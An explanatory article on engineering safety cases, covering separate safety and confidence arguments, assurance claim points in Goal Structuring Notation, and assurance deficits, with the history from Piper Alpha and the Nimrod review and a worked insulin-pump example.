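# Separate safety and confidence arguments, and the handling of assurance deficits

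## What a safety case argues, and why doubt was given its own argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually has to produce one, and a regulator or other independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. In Britain, nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft gain approval this way, and makers of cars and medical devices write safety cases too.

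In 2011 Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed that engineers split the single argument they had been writing into two. The first would explain how the system could hurt people and how its designers control those dangers. The second would give the reasons for believing the first. The four researchers, from the University of York and the University of Virginia, were responding to problems they saw in safety cases.

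### Where safety cases came from

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the older way of assuring safety as retrospective. Investigators studied accidents, authorities published the practices that would have prevented them, and builders showed that they had followed those practices. This works well enough for building codes, but it does little to assure the safety of a machine that can fail in new ways.

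The change came in Britain, mostly after disasters. The nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and another on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Regulations of 1992 put some of his main recommendations into force, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a study by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

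Rushby notes that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry then fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to know how much of that fall was due to safety cases, since a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha changes an industry in many ways at once. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked in 2020 for research on whether safety cases are worth their cost. They called the evidence poor, but added that hardly any safety activity is easy to evaluate. All three work at York, where much of the method comes from.

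Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor that relied more on computers, and they had no good way to fit the computers into the narrative. So they began to require an explicit argument for why the evidence met the safety goals. Even then, the argument usually came as pages of prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid wrote in *Safety Case Development* (1995) that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument, though they often found a convincing one.

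### How claims, inferences and evidence fit together

The York group's answer was to draw the argument as a diagram. Its Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) dates from the 1990s, as does a rival notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence, from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Hawkins and colleagues use a small example, an unnamed system with two hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to harm. The evidence in the example is a set of test results.

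| GSN element | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, which is either true or false | "System is acceptably safe to operate"; below it, "Hazard 1 mitigated" and "Hazard 2 mitigated" |
| Strategy | The way an author breaks a goal into smaller goals | Argue over all hazards |
| Context | Information a reader needs in order to interpret a goal or strategy | The list of hazards |
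| Assumption | Something the author takes as true without arguing for it here | The list is complete and correct |
| Solution | A pointer to an item of evidence | Test results for hazard 1 |

The diagram is read from the top, starting with the claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate. That claim is supported by a second one, that the engineers dealt with every hazard on the list. Test results support this for hazard 1, but nothing yet supports it for hazard 2. Readers can see the gap at once, which is a good part of the reason for drawing the diagram.

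Weaver, Despotou and colleagues warn in *Combining Software Evidence* (York, 2005) that an argument without evidence is unfounded, and that evidence without an argument is unexplained, because nobody can tell which claim a given test report supports. They also distinguish two ways that several items can support one claim. The claims about hazards 1 and 2 give linked support, because each covers a different part of the claim above and the step fails if either is missing. If an independent analysis of hazard 1 were added to the tests, the analysis and the tests would give convergent support, because each bears on the whole claim about that hazard by itself.

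Safety arguments are mostly inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but do not guarantee it as they would in a deductive argument. Weaver and colleagues think a provably valid and sound argument is out of reach for most systems. Someone could therefore accept every claim in the diagram and still doubt the inferences that connect them. Suppose hazards 1 and 2 are both under control, but there is a hazard 3 that nobody listed. Both lower goals are true, and the system is still dangerous. Rushby points out that no method for measuring the strength of an inductive argument is generally accepted, so evaluating a safety case is largely a matter of judgement.

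### How a passed test can mislead

The line from a claim down to its evidence is as open to doubt as the line between two claims. Hawkins and colleagues make the point with software testing. Take an insulin pump, the device they use for their longer example, and suppose the claim is that its software never delivers more than a set dose. The engineers run their tests and every one passes. They could still be wrong about the pump, for reasons such as these:

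- The test cases are poor. The safety requirement covers, say, a patient who asks for two doses in quick succession, and nobody wrote a test for that.
- The coverage is imperfect. The tests exercise some paths through the code and miss others. This is unavoidable to a degree, since no one can test every path in software of even moderate size.
- The oracle is faulty. An oracle is whatever the testers use to decide whether an output is right, for instance a table of expected doses. If the table has the same mistake in it as the software, the software passes.
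- The testers tested the wrong version. They worked on last month's build and the factory ships this month's. Weaver and colleagues would give such evidence no weight at all.

Testers can also depart from the procedure without noticing, and results can suffer corruption between collection and analysis.

None of these is a fault in the pump. A bad oracle leaves the engineers with less reason than they thought they had to believe that nobody will get an overdose, but it does not itself cause one. Hawkins and colleagues call any such gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence an assurance deficit.

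### The complaint against the single argument

A conscientious author wants to answer these doubts, and in 2011 the usual practice was to do so in the same argument as everything else. Goals about the testers' training, the reliability of the test tool, the review of the test plan and the control of software versions would sit beside the goals about overdoses. All of these are relevant to whether the pump is safe, but relevance excludes very little. Hawkins and colleagues complain that authors seem to include an item if it has "any possible bearing" on the safety of the system. By that standard, a report on the test tool's reliability goes in, then evidence that the report's writer was competent, and so on with no natural place to stop.

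Combining the safety and confidence arguments makes the result hard to review as well as large. A goal about training records appears in the same kind of box as a goal about dangerously low blood sugar, and the reader has to work out which one directly addresses harm to the patient. Authors include things "just in case" without explaining their purpose, and leave out necessary things because nobody notices the omissions in so large an argument. Gaps in either kind of reasoning are also harder to see, so a reviewer can reach the end without noticing that the most important step has very little support.

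Hawkins and colleagues based this complaint on experience. They did not survey safety cases or count how much of a typical one deals with hazards and how much with test tools. Wilson and colleagues had already noted in the 1990s that safety cases were getting larger, more complex and more expensive, but they attributed this to more complex systems and stricter certification standards, which would make a safety case longer however well its author arranged it.

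### The Nimrod review

Hawkins and colleagues cite outside support from *The Nimrod Review* of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of the Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane Nimrod XV230. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in flight. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

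The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the RAF had outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers, and that few of the people who flew and maintained the planes knew it existed. The contractors had left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that proved fatal, and officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint session.

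Haddon-Cave's review also listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, several of which resembled the complaint from York and Virginia. The documents were too long, sometimes because a consultant wanted to justify an invoice. They gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Writers set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He also criticised the use of GSN, having seen diagrams that were yards long.

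Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that failing to distinguish the two kinds of argument, and adding material just in case, leads to the lack of focus on risk that Haddon-Cave observed. That seems right about the length and clutter of safety cases, but it explains less of what happened with the Nimrod. People assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the hazard of a fuel fire in a place known to be dangerous stayed open on the hazard list. A contractor could make the same mistakes in two separate arguments. Haddon-Cave's own remedy was to rename safety cases "risk cases", write them in-house and keep them short and easy to understand, and none of his six principles calls for a second argument. His review is also not fully independent support for separating the arguments, because he says he shared the concerns of John McDermid and Tim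 Kelly at York, and Kelly is one of the four people behind the 2011 proposal.

### The proposal

York researchers had been working towards a separate confidence argument for some years. Rob Weaver's 2003 doctoral thesis was about constructing and assuring arguments for software safety, and in 2005 Weaver and colleagues asked safety case authors to state in the argument how much confidence each claim deserves. In 2007 Ibrahim Habli and Kelly examined how arguments about a product relate to arguments about the process that produced it.

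Hawkins and colleagues then proposed the "assured safety argument", which is mainly a rule about what may go where. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and everything in it must have a direct role in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. A test report can appear there as evidence, but a claim about the report's quality goes into a separate confidence argument, which explains why a sceptical reader should accept the steps, background information and evidence in the safety argument. The two arguments are linked at marked places called assurance claim points. For example, "the pump cannot deliver more than the set dose" stays in the safety argument, while "an independent team checked the table of expected doses" goes into the confidence argument, linked to the point where the test results come in.

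The rule also limits the confidence argument. Each piece of it has to attach to a particular step, item of context or item of evidence in the safety argument, so an author may not fill it with general reassurance about the company's good practices or include a training certificate that has nothing to attach to. This gives authors the filter they lacked before, although it does not specify how much support is enough for a step that qualifies.

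Hawkins and colleagues expect separate arguments to give developers a clearer idea of how to build each argument and which development and assurance work it requires. Reviewers should be able to go straight to the parts with weak support. Separate arguments could also help regulators apply standards with undefined terms. Defence Standard 00-56, the British Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management, required a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" without defining those words. With two arguments, a regulator can at least ask first whether the argument about hazards would show the system to be safe if its parts hold, and then whether there is good reason to think that they hold.

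The 2011 paper offers little evidence for these gains. It reports from "preliminary experience" that the arguments became clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but it gives no measurements. The rest of the field was also slow to adopt separate arguments, and in 2025 Hawkins still described the single, unified argument as the most common kind.

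## How assurance claim points join the two arguments

The split depends on a rule from Hawkins and colleagues that the safety argument may include only claims about the system that have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. That chain includes the failures that could cause the hazard and the design features that would stop them. Design descriptions and test reports may appear only as evidence or context.

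The rule excludes claims about tests, even those that sound like claims about the device. For example, "the low-battery alarm on the insulin pump passed all its tests" is a claim about tests, and a test does not itself protect a patient whose battery is running down. The author has to claim instead that the alarm sounds before the battery goes flat, and cite the test report beneath that claim as evidence.

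### What the safety argument takes for granted

In a safety argument without a confidence argument, the author gives no reasons for asserting that certain claims are enough to support another, that a list is the right one, or that a report supports a claim. Hawkins and colleagues call these asserted inference, asserted context and asserted solution. An assurance claim point (ACP) marks where the author makes such an assertion. On a GSN diagram, it is a small black rectangle on the line between two elements, labelled with a name such as ACP1. Readers use the name to find the part of the confidence argument that gives the reasons for the assertion.

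An author asserts an inference whenever they use some claims to support another. In the small example with two hazards, the claims that hazard 1 and hazard 2 are under control support the claim that the system is acceptably safe. The assurance claim point goes on the line from the upper claim down to the strategy. At that point, a reader assumes the lower claims are true and asks whether they are enough to support the upper one.

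An author who attaches a list, definition or assumption to a claim or strategy takes for granted that it is the right context. The claim point goes on the line to the context element and concerns whether the context is appropriate, meaning suited to this system and this use, and whether it is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a list of the ways a piece of equipment can fail. A list drawn up for a valve in a heated factory might be flawless but inappropriate for the same valve on an oil platform in winter. A list for the right valve in the right place might be untrustworthy because a page is missing.

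In GSN, context applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to, so a wrong definition at the top of the diagram can affect the whole argument.

An author asserts a solution by citing evidence for a claim, and the claim point goes on the line from the claim to the evidence. The questions are again whether the evidence is appropriate and trustworthy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of stress testing a component that has to withstand certain forces in operation. A reader would want to know whether this type of stress test can show that the component withstands those forces, and whether the testers followed the procedure faithfully.

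The goal in this example is "Stress testing of component demonstrates that defined operating forces can be tolerated", which is a claim about testing. Under the paper's own rule, it should say that the component tolerates the forces. The slip does no harm in a small illustration, but it suggests that the rule takes some discipline to follow, since even the paper that introduced it contains a violation.

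Hawkins and colleagues ask for separate confidence arguments for an inference and for the context attached to it, even when the two are close together on the diagram. Suppose the strategy is to deal with every hazard on a list. A reader might doubt the context because they think the list is incomplete. A reader might also accept the list as complete but doubt the inference, because a system can be unsafe even with all its listed hazards under control, for example if two tolerable risks add up to an intolerable one. More work on the hazard list would not resolve this second doubt.

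### The insulin pump

In the 2011 paper's example of a hypothetical insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three items of context are attached to it: the pump's design documentation, details of the patients and where they will use the pump, and definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". The strategy is to argue safety by addressing every credible hazard, and a list of those hazards is attached to it. Below the strategy are five claims, each stating that the designers have adequately reduced one risk: hypoglycaemia (blood sugar that is too low), hyperglycaemia (blood sugar that is too high), electric shock, infection, or an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

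Hawkins and colleagues develop only the claim about hypoglycaemia further. Too much insulin causes it, so they consider each way the pump delivers insulin: basal infusion (a steady background supply), bolus (a larger dose that covers a meal or corrects high blood sugar), and priming (filling the tubing before use). They split the bolus claim again, according to whether the patient commanded the infusion.

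The two levels have five claim points each. Those with an S in their names concern inferences and those with an A concern context.

| Claim point | What it marks | What a sceptical reader would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| ACP.S1 | The step from the top claim to the credible hazards | Is the pump adequately safe if its designers have dealt with every credible hazard? |
| ACP.A1 | The design documentation | Does it describe the pump accurately? |
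| ACP.A2 | The list of credible hazards | Is any hazard missing or badly defined? |
| ACP.A3 | The details of patients and places of use | Are they accurate, or will people use the pump somewhere else? |
| ACP.A4 | The definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" | Do they fit how people will really use the pump, for instance if a hospital uses it in an unplanned way? |
| ACP.S2 | The step from hypoglycaemia to the delivery modes | Does preventing excess insulin in each mode deal with the risk of hypoglycaemia? |
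| ACP.A5 | The list of three delivery modes | Is there a fourth? |
| ACP.S3 | The split into commanded and uncommanded infusions | Do the two cases cover every way in which a bolus could be too large? |
| ACP.A6 | The definition of a commanded infusion | Is it the right definition for this argument? |
| ACP.A7 | The definition of an uncommanded infusion | Is it the right definition for this argument? |

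Hawkins and colleagues think the confidence argument for ACP.S1 is simple to write, because safety engineers widely accept the strategy of arguing over hazards. The one for ACP.S2 looks harder. A patient's blood sugar can also fall too low after a normal dose if the patient skips the meal or exercises hard, and the author would have to explain whether "excess insulin" covers this.

ACP.S3 divides infusions into commanded and uncommanded. Every infusion must be one or the other, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that an author might simply point out this tautology. But the split also depends on clear definitions. The example defines commanded infusions as those that occur at the times and in the amounts that the patient requested, and uncommanded infusions as any others. Some modern pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, so an attacker could send a command that the patient never gave.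 Hawkins and colleagues warn that the definition at ACP.A6 might not make clear whether the resulting infusion counts as commanded. One engineer could treat it as commanded and another as uncommanded, and each could leave it to the other, even though the split at ACP.S3 is logically complete.

The paper works out part of the confidence argument for only one of the ten assurance claim points, ACP.A1, where one concern is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. The pump example contains no asserted solution because the published branch stops before it reaches any evidence. A complete version would also need claim points for the tests and analyses and for the other four risks.

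### Graydon's objection about context

Seven of the ten points concern context. Graydon, who wrote the 2011 proposal with three others, came to think that these seven rested on a confusion. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* (2014), he compared the proposal with the two most authoritative definitions of GSN, Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis and the standard that a group of GSN users published in 2011. He found that the definitions are vague about what context does, and that the guidance for assured safety arguments contradicts them.

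He begins with a claim that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, with a context element attached that reads "Control System Definition". There are at least three things that an author could mean by attaching it:

- The system in operation matches the definition.
- The definition identifies which system the argument is about.
- The document is there for readers who want more detail.

Only the first of these could turn out to be false and so undermine the argument. The 2011 standard seems to rule it out, since under that standard authors should not use context for information meant to support a claim. For example, it is an error to claim a failure rate and attach a fault tree (an analysis of how smaller failures combine into a larger one) as context. The fault tree is evidence, so the author should present it as a solution. Graydon thinks the other two readings remain plausible.

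In the insulin pump, however, context does support a claim. The argument moves from five risks to the safety of the whole pump, and this step fails if there is a sixth credible hazard. No goal in the diagram states that the hazard list is complete, so the author must be claiming this by attaching the list. Hawkins and colleagues confirm this when they say that ACP.A2 concerns whether the list is complete and correct. Graydon concludes that attaching context in an assured safety argument claims both that the attached item is what its name implies, such as the hazard list for this pump, and that it has every property the argument beneath it needs. Under the standard, context is not supposed to make claims of that kind.

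Graydon shows how this could go wrong with two imaginary reviewers who divide a large argument between them. The first takes the hazard list as an explanation of the term "hazard list" and so sees nothing to check. The second, reviewing the claims further down, takes the list as a claim of completeness and assumes that somebody has checked it. The system could then go into service with a serious hazard that nobody has dealt with. Graydon does not report a real case of this. A claim point on the hazard list ought to alert both reviewers, so the danger seems greatest when the author has left it out or the argument does not use claim points at all.

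His remedy is to use context only to explain terms. Each context element would consist of a term, a colon and its explanation, and readers would interpret the argument as if the explanation replaced the term. An author could not give a term two explanations in the same part of the argument, or use a term in its own explanation. Explained terms should look different from the surrounding text, and authors should avoid terms whose everyday meaning might mislead a reader. Although an explanation can be unclear, it needs no confidence argument because it cannot be false. Anything that could be false belongs in another element, such as a goal, an assumption or a justification, which is the GSN element for an author's reasons for a claim or strategy.

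Graydon then reworks the insulin pump argument. "Insulin pump" now means the device in a given design document, as the manufacturer ships it to wholesalers. "Identified credible hazards" means the hazards in the hazard log. He adds the word "identified" because "credible hazards" alone suggests that none are missing. He also adds a claim, alongside the five about risks, that the hazard log contains all credible hazards. ACP.A2 is removed, and the argument's author has to support the new claim with evidence like any other.

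This puts the question of completeness where a reviewer will see it, which seems a clear improvement. But it conflicts with the rule about the safety argument, because a claim about the contents of a hazard log is a claim about a document. Graydon considers moving the claim into a justification, which would keep it apart from the claims about risks, but he does not discuss the rule. An author could perhaps follow the rule and still show reviewers the question of completeness by writing that the pump has no credible hazards other than the five. That is a claim about the pump, and the hazard log and the work behind it would be evidence for it.

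He also disagrees that every assertion needs its own piece of confidence argument. At the step from the hazard log to the five risks, the only remaining doubt is whether the five claims cover everything in the log. Reviewers will check that anyway, so he sees no reason to require an argument about it.

Graydon's definition would require some extra wording, since authors who now use one hazard log for several purposes would have to explain each term separately. He accepts this for the sake of clarity. He is less sure whether engineers use context for some purpose that his definition would rule out. He looked for one and found none, but he had very few published arguments to examine.

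### Claim points in the GSN standard

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for people who work in system safety, maintains the GSN standard through a volunteer working group. Claim points first appeared in version 3 of the standard in May 2021, ten years after Hawkins and colleagues introduced them. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists them as new notation. Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly are among the contributors to the standard, so the inclusion of their method is not an independent endorsement of it.

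SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) mostly uses "Assurance Claim Point", but its change history uses "Argument Claim Points". The standard also calls the safety argument the "risk argument".

SCSC does not require claim points. An author who uses them should give each one a unique identifier and write a confidence argument for it. Readers use the identifier to find that argument, which can be a paragraph of ordinary text, a goal in the same diagram, or a goal in a separate module (a self-contained block of argument). If the argument is in a separate module, the module's name follows the identifier in square brackets, as in ACP1[Confidence].

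When several goals jointly support another, SCSC treats the inference as indivisible, so the black square marking the claim point goes on the line from the upper goal to the strategy. A square on a line below the strategy would be ambiguous, because a reader could not tell whether the author meant that one goal or the whole inference. When several items of evidence support a goal without a strategy in between, one claim point covers all of them.

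The main change from 2011 is that an author can now put a claim point on an element as well as on a line. Trustworthiness and appropriateness used to share a claim point, and this change separates them. Trustworthiness is a property of a document, so its claim point goes on the element that refers to the document. Appropriateness depends on the relation between the document and the claim, so its claim point stays on the line. In SCSC's redrawn version of the pump, ACP.A1 becomes ACP.A1a on the line and ACP.A1b on the element. The other three items of context are split in the same way, which takes the top level of the diagram from five claim points to nine. That is a lot, but the separation seems useful for a document that an author cites in several places, because one argument could show that the document is trustworthy and a short one at each place could show that it is appropriate there.

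SCSC's slides on the changes allow a claim point on an assumption or a justification, while the standard mentions only elements that refer to an artefact, such as solutions and context. The standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so an author who put a claim point on one would be offering reasons for something they had chosen not to argue. The author can still put a claim point on the line to the assumption and give reasons there for thinking that the assumption is a fair one to make.

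Version 3 does not resolve Graydon's objection. It still warns against using context to support a claim, with the same fault tree example, but its version of the pump example still has the list of credible hazards as context, so the contradiction is now within a single document. SCSC concedes more generally that its guidance does not clearly address how the new parts of the notation interact, and says that the next version should deal with this. No version 4 seems to have followed. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation*, a page about the consultancy's software for drawing these diagrams, gives version 3 as the latest.

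The standard gives little detail on what a confidence argument should contain. It refers readers to a companion document, SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which came out three months later.

### Claim points for the system in operation

Most guidance on safety cases is about a system's design, but much of what keeps a system safe happens after the designers have finished. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes a separate argument about safety in operation, linked to the design-time safety argument at operational claim points (OCPs). OCPs are adapted from assurance claim points and use the same black square with a different label.

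This would be a fourth argument, beside the safety and confidence arguments and the conformance argument that several of the same researchers had proposed after 2011. A conformance argument explains how the developers met the relevant standards.

Fenn and colleagues cite 2012 research by Jan Hayes, which found that operational managers rarely think in terms of risk. These managers follow rules and keep the barriers against particular accidents in good order. Acfield and Weaver concluded in the same year that a safety case was the wrong tool for the operational phase, and preferred diagrams that show barriers between causes and consequences. Fenn and colleagues reply that operators who see only the barriers may not understand how each one reduces risk, and so may not know what they can safely change. They therefore want operators to have an argument that omits the design details but is traceable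 to the design argument. Such an argument might have been more useful to the Nimrod's crews and maintainers than the aircraft's actual safety case.

An operational claim point usually goes on an item of context or evidence that could stop being valid once the system is in use. For context, the obvious examples are temperature or pressure limits, which hold only if operators respect them. Evidence might be in doubt because of staff changes or the system's servicing history. Some evidence cannot exist at design time. A design document can specify collision avoidance equipment for a military aircraft, but the records showing that a particular aircraft has the equipment, and that it still works, come later.

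Fenn and colleagues return to the insulin pump. They attach an operational claim point, OCP20, to the definition of routine use for different patients in different places. The operational argument must show that people continue to use the pump in roughly that way throughout its life. Where medical staff supervise the patient, the argument relies on the hospital's procedures and on audits that check whether staff follow them. For unsupervised patients, it relies on training and regular follow-up, every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve months for established ones.

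The list of credible hazards is marked with both an assurance claim point and an operational claim point, OCP21. The assurance claim point requires reasons to think the list was sufficiently complete when the designers wrote it, while OCP21 requires reasons to think someone will notice if a new hazard appears while patients are using the pump. The distinction is useful because a hazard list that was as good as anyone could make it at approval can be out of date five years later.

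Their other example is the emergency chute on an airliner. If someone opens a door in an emergency, the chute should deploy automatically, so the cabin crew have to switch the doors to manual before opening them at the end of a normal flight. The design argument depends on operations in two places:

- The chute's design requires routine maintenance. The operational argument cites the servicing schedule, an independent inspector who has to approve any work on the chute, and a review of the maintenance log before each flight.
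- The crew have to carry out the switch to manual correctly. The operational argument cites crew training, a second person's check on every flight, and rehearsals in a simulator.

Some of this is hard to distinguish from a confidence argument. An inspector's approval is a reason to believe that a maintainer did the work properly, and Fenn and colleagues say that its purpose is to provide confidence. Crew training is a reason to believe that the crew will follow the procedure. In 2011, reasons like these would naturally have gone in the confidence argument. In practice, the operational argument seems to differ in who supplies the evidence and when. That may be a good enough reason to separate it, since a manufacturer usually hands the system over to a different organisation, and both need to know what the manufacturer is relying on the operator to do.

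So far the idea exists only in illustrations. Fenn and colleagues plan to evaluate it with designers and operators, and to work out how one design argument could connect to the operational arguments of several operators. They also see a need to check whether several operational safeguards could fail for the same reason. This could happen in their own example, where the maintenance and cabin crew arguments both rely on a second person to check the first person's work. A staff shortage at the airline might weaken both checks at once.

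## What a confidence argument says about inferences and evidence

The confidence argument for an assurance claim point starts from the claim that there is sufficient confidence in the assertion marked there, and then gives the reasons. Hawkins and colleagues say that these reasons should convince a sceptical reader of three things:

- There are grounds for believing that the assertion is probably true.
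- The author has identified the assurance deficits in it.
- The deficits that remain are not serious enough to cause concern.

Most authors would give the grounds anyway. These are usually claims about development work, such as the quality of a test plan or the control of software versions, which the author may not put in the safety argument. The author divides each claim into smaller ones until any reasonable observer would accept that the document cited for each is positive evidence. This is a low bar, since even a certificate from a one-day course is positive, though weak, evidence that a tester was competent. The strength of a confidence argument therefore depends mostly on how well the author deals with the deficits.

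Hawkins and colleagues describe deficits as blind spots in the argument, where the missing evidence could support or undermine the claim. Their example is a program that must always return a value. Suppose nobody has done a control flow analysis, which traces the routes through the code and can reveal a loop with no exit. The analysis might show that there are no such loops, which would support the claim, or it might reveal one, which would be counter-evidence. The argument's author should therefore ask how likely the analysis is to reveal an infinite loop. Authors could search for counter-evidence forever, but a list of deficits at least gives them places to look.

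All of this reasoning is in words. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can be expressed as the probability that a claim is true. But they think that unless the evidence is purely statistical, someone has to reason about the sources of doubt before putting numbers on them, and they leave that step to people who find it useful.

### The pattern for an inference

The 2011 method provides templates, which GSN users call patterns, for confidence arguments. A pattern has blanks for the author to fill in, and it can mark claims that need repeating or that the author may choose between.

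Take ACP.S2 in the insulin pump argument, the step from "the designers have controlled the risk of excess insulin in every delivery mode" to "the designers have controlled the risk of hypoglycaemia". Hawkins and colleagues do not fill in the pattern for this step, but an author who did might write something like this:

| Claim in the pattern | What the author has to show | What it might mean for ACP.S2 |
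|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Credible support exists for the truth of the inference | Excess insulin is the main way in which a pump can lower a patient's blood sugar too far |
| CC2 | The author has identified the deficits in the inference | The author looked for ways in which blood sugar could fall too far after a correct dose, and found skipped meals and hard exercise |
| CC3 | The remaining deficits are acceptable | The step holds despite skipped meals and exercise |
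| CC4 | One particular deficit is acceptable | The step holds despite skipped meals |
| CC5 | Significant counter-evidence for that deficit is unlikely to exist | A search would probably not find patients who came to harm because they took a normal dose and then missed the meal |
| CC6 | The safety argument is not very sensitive to that deficit | Something else in the argument protects a patient who misses the meal |

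The author needs to show the sceptic CC1, CC2 and CC3. To support CC3, the author goes through a list of the remaining deficits, writes one copy of CC4 for each, and supports each copy with CC5, CC6 or both.

CC3 is worth little without CC2, because an author who has found no deficits has none to justify. The pattern lists the deficits as context, and CC2 is the claim that somebody has done the work of finding them. Graydon later wanted the same treatment for hazards. Proving that a list of deficits is complete is no easier than proving that a list of hazards is, and Hawkins and colleagues ask only that it be as complete as practicable.

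To apply CC5, the author has to guess the result of work that nobody has done. For a short program with two loops, the author can easily judge whether a control flow analysis would find an infinite loop. For a large program, guessing might be nearly as hard as doing the analysis, in which case the author may as well do it.

CC6 is the claim that the safety argument would still hold if there were a problem in the blind spot. It leaves open whether there is one. For instance, an infinite loop might do little harm if a separate timer restarts the processor whenever the program hangs.

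In the missed-meal example, both claims look false. Low blood sugar after insulin without food is a well-known danger, so a search would find cases, and nothing else in the published part of the pump argument addresses it. CC4 therefore fails, and the author has to change something, perhaps by adding a branch to the safety argument about correct doses that the patient does not follow with food. The pattern has worked as intended, because trying to write the confidence argument led the author to a flaw in the safety argument.

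Hawkins and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether a confidence argument needs both CC5 and CC6. Their diagram requires at least one of the two, but their description of the pattern lists both as things to show for each deficit, and in the pump example they say both need to be considered. The diagram's version is defensible. They suggest judging the risk of a deficit by how likely the assertion is to be false and how much damage that would do to the safety argument, then comparing this risk with the cost of addressing the deficit. CC5 is roughly about likelihood and CC6 about damage, so a deficit might be tolerable if either is low enough. But if a false assertion would completely undermine the safety argument, the assertion has to be very unlikely to be false, and the pattern gives no threshold for this.

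CC6 also cannot be used everywhere, because it needs convergent support, meaning that something else in the safety argument bears on the same conclusion. At ACP.S1, the author moves from the five hazards to the safety of the whole pump, and nothing else in the argument supports that conclusion. Good evidence about the five hazards cannot make up for an error in this step, so an author who wants to excuse a deficit there can use only CC5.

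### The pattern for an item of evidence

For an asserted solution, the author makes the same three-part argument twice. CC10 is the claim that there is sufficient confidence in the evidence's trustworthiness, and CC20 is the claim that there is sufficient confidence in the appropriateness of using it here. To support CC10, the author shows that credible support exists (CC11), that the deficits in trustworthiness have been identified (CC12) and that the remaining ones are acceptable (CC13). CC21, CC22 and CC23 are the corresponding claims about appropriateness. The author supports CC13 and CC23 in the same way as CC3, one deficit at a time.

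Suppose the claim is that the pump's motor stops when the software sends a stop command, and the evidence is a test of the software on a simulator. If the testers followed the procedure, used the right version and kept the results safe, the evidence is trustworthy. It may still not be appropriate, because a simulated motor always stops and a real one can jam.

Hawkins and colleagues separate the argument that evidence is trustworthy from the argument that it suits the claim, because the first is generally easier to make and they want authors to pay attention to both. That seems right. A company with a decent quality system already has the signed procedures, calibration certificates and version records it needs to argue for trustworthiness. Those records don't show that a simulator test is the right evidence for a claim about a motor, so somebody has to think about it. In a single argument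 about the quality of the evidence, an author would probably concentrate on the records and neglect that question. An author can still write a weak argument under CC20, but a reviewer will notice the weakness.

The pattern's wording blurs the distinction in one place. CC11 and CC21 both read "Credible support exists for" the asserted solution, but one doesn't mention trustworthiness and the other doesn't mention appropriateness. An author filling in the template has to infer from each claim's position what kind of support it needs.

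### The pump's design document

Hawkins and colleagues use the evidence pattern for ACP.A1, the claim point on the pump's design document, and fill in only the claims about remaining deficits. Two of the deficits concern trustworthiness and one concerns appropriateness.

| Deficit | Why counter-evidence is unlikely | Why the safety argument is not sensitive to it |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial word processor might have corrupted the document | Nobody has reported deficiencies in the word processor | Tests and analysis of the pump elsewhere in the argument would reveal a defect in the document |
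| The argument might cite the wrong version of the document | No support given | No support given |
| A patient might alter the pump, so that the document no longer describes it | Patients are generally considered responsible, and there are no reports of tampering | The pump checks its own operation for consistency and would very probably detect tampering and raise an alarm |

The claim about the word processor is hard to believe as it stands. Widely used commercial software nearly always has reported faults, so the claim would have to be narrower, for example that nobody has reported a fault that changes numbers without warning. Even that would be weak evidence, because people who found a decimal point missing from a table of doses would probably blame the typist and not report it to the word processor's maker.

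The point about sensitivity is better. If the pump behaves differently on the test bench from how the document describes it, somebody should notice. Hawkins and colleagues rely here on the tests and analysis being an independent source of information about the design, and that depends on when the corruption happened and what the testers worked from. If it happened after the engineers had built the pump, the tests would reveal the difference. But if it happened earlier, the engineers may have built the pump to the corrupted table, and the testers may have used the same table to decide what the pump should do. If both did, every test would pass. To rule this out, the author would need to add that the testers took their expected results from a different source.

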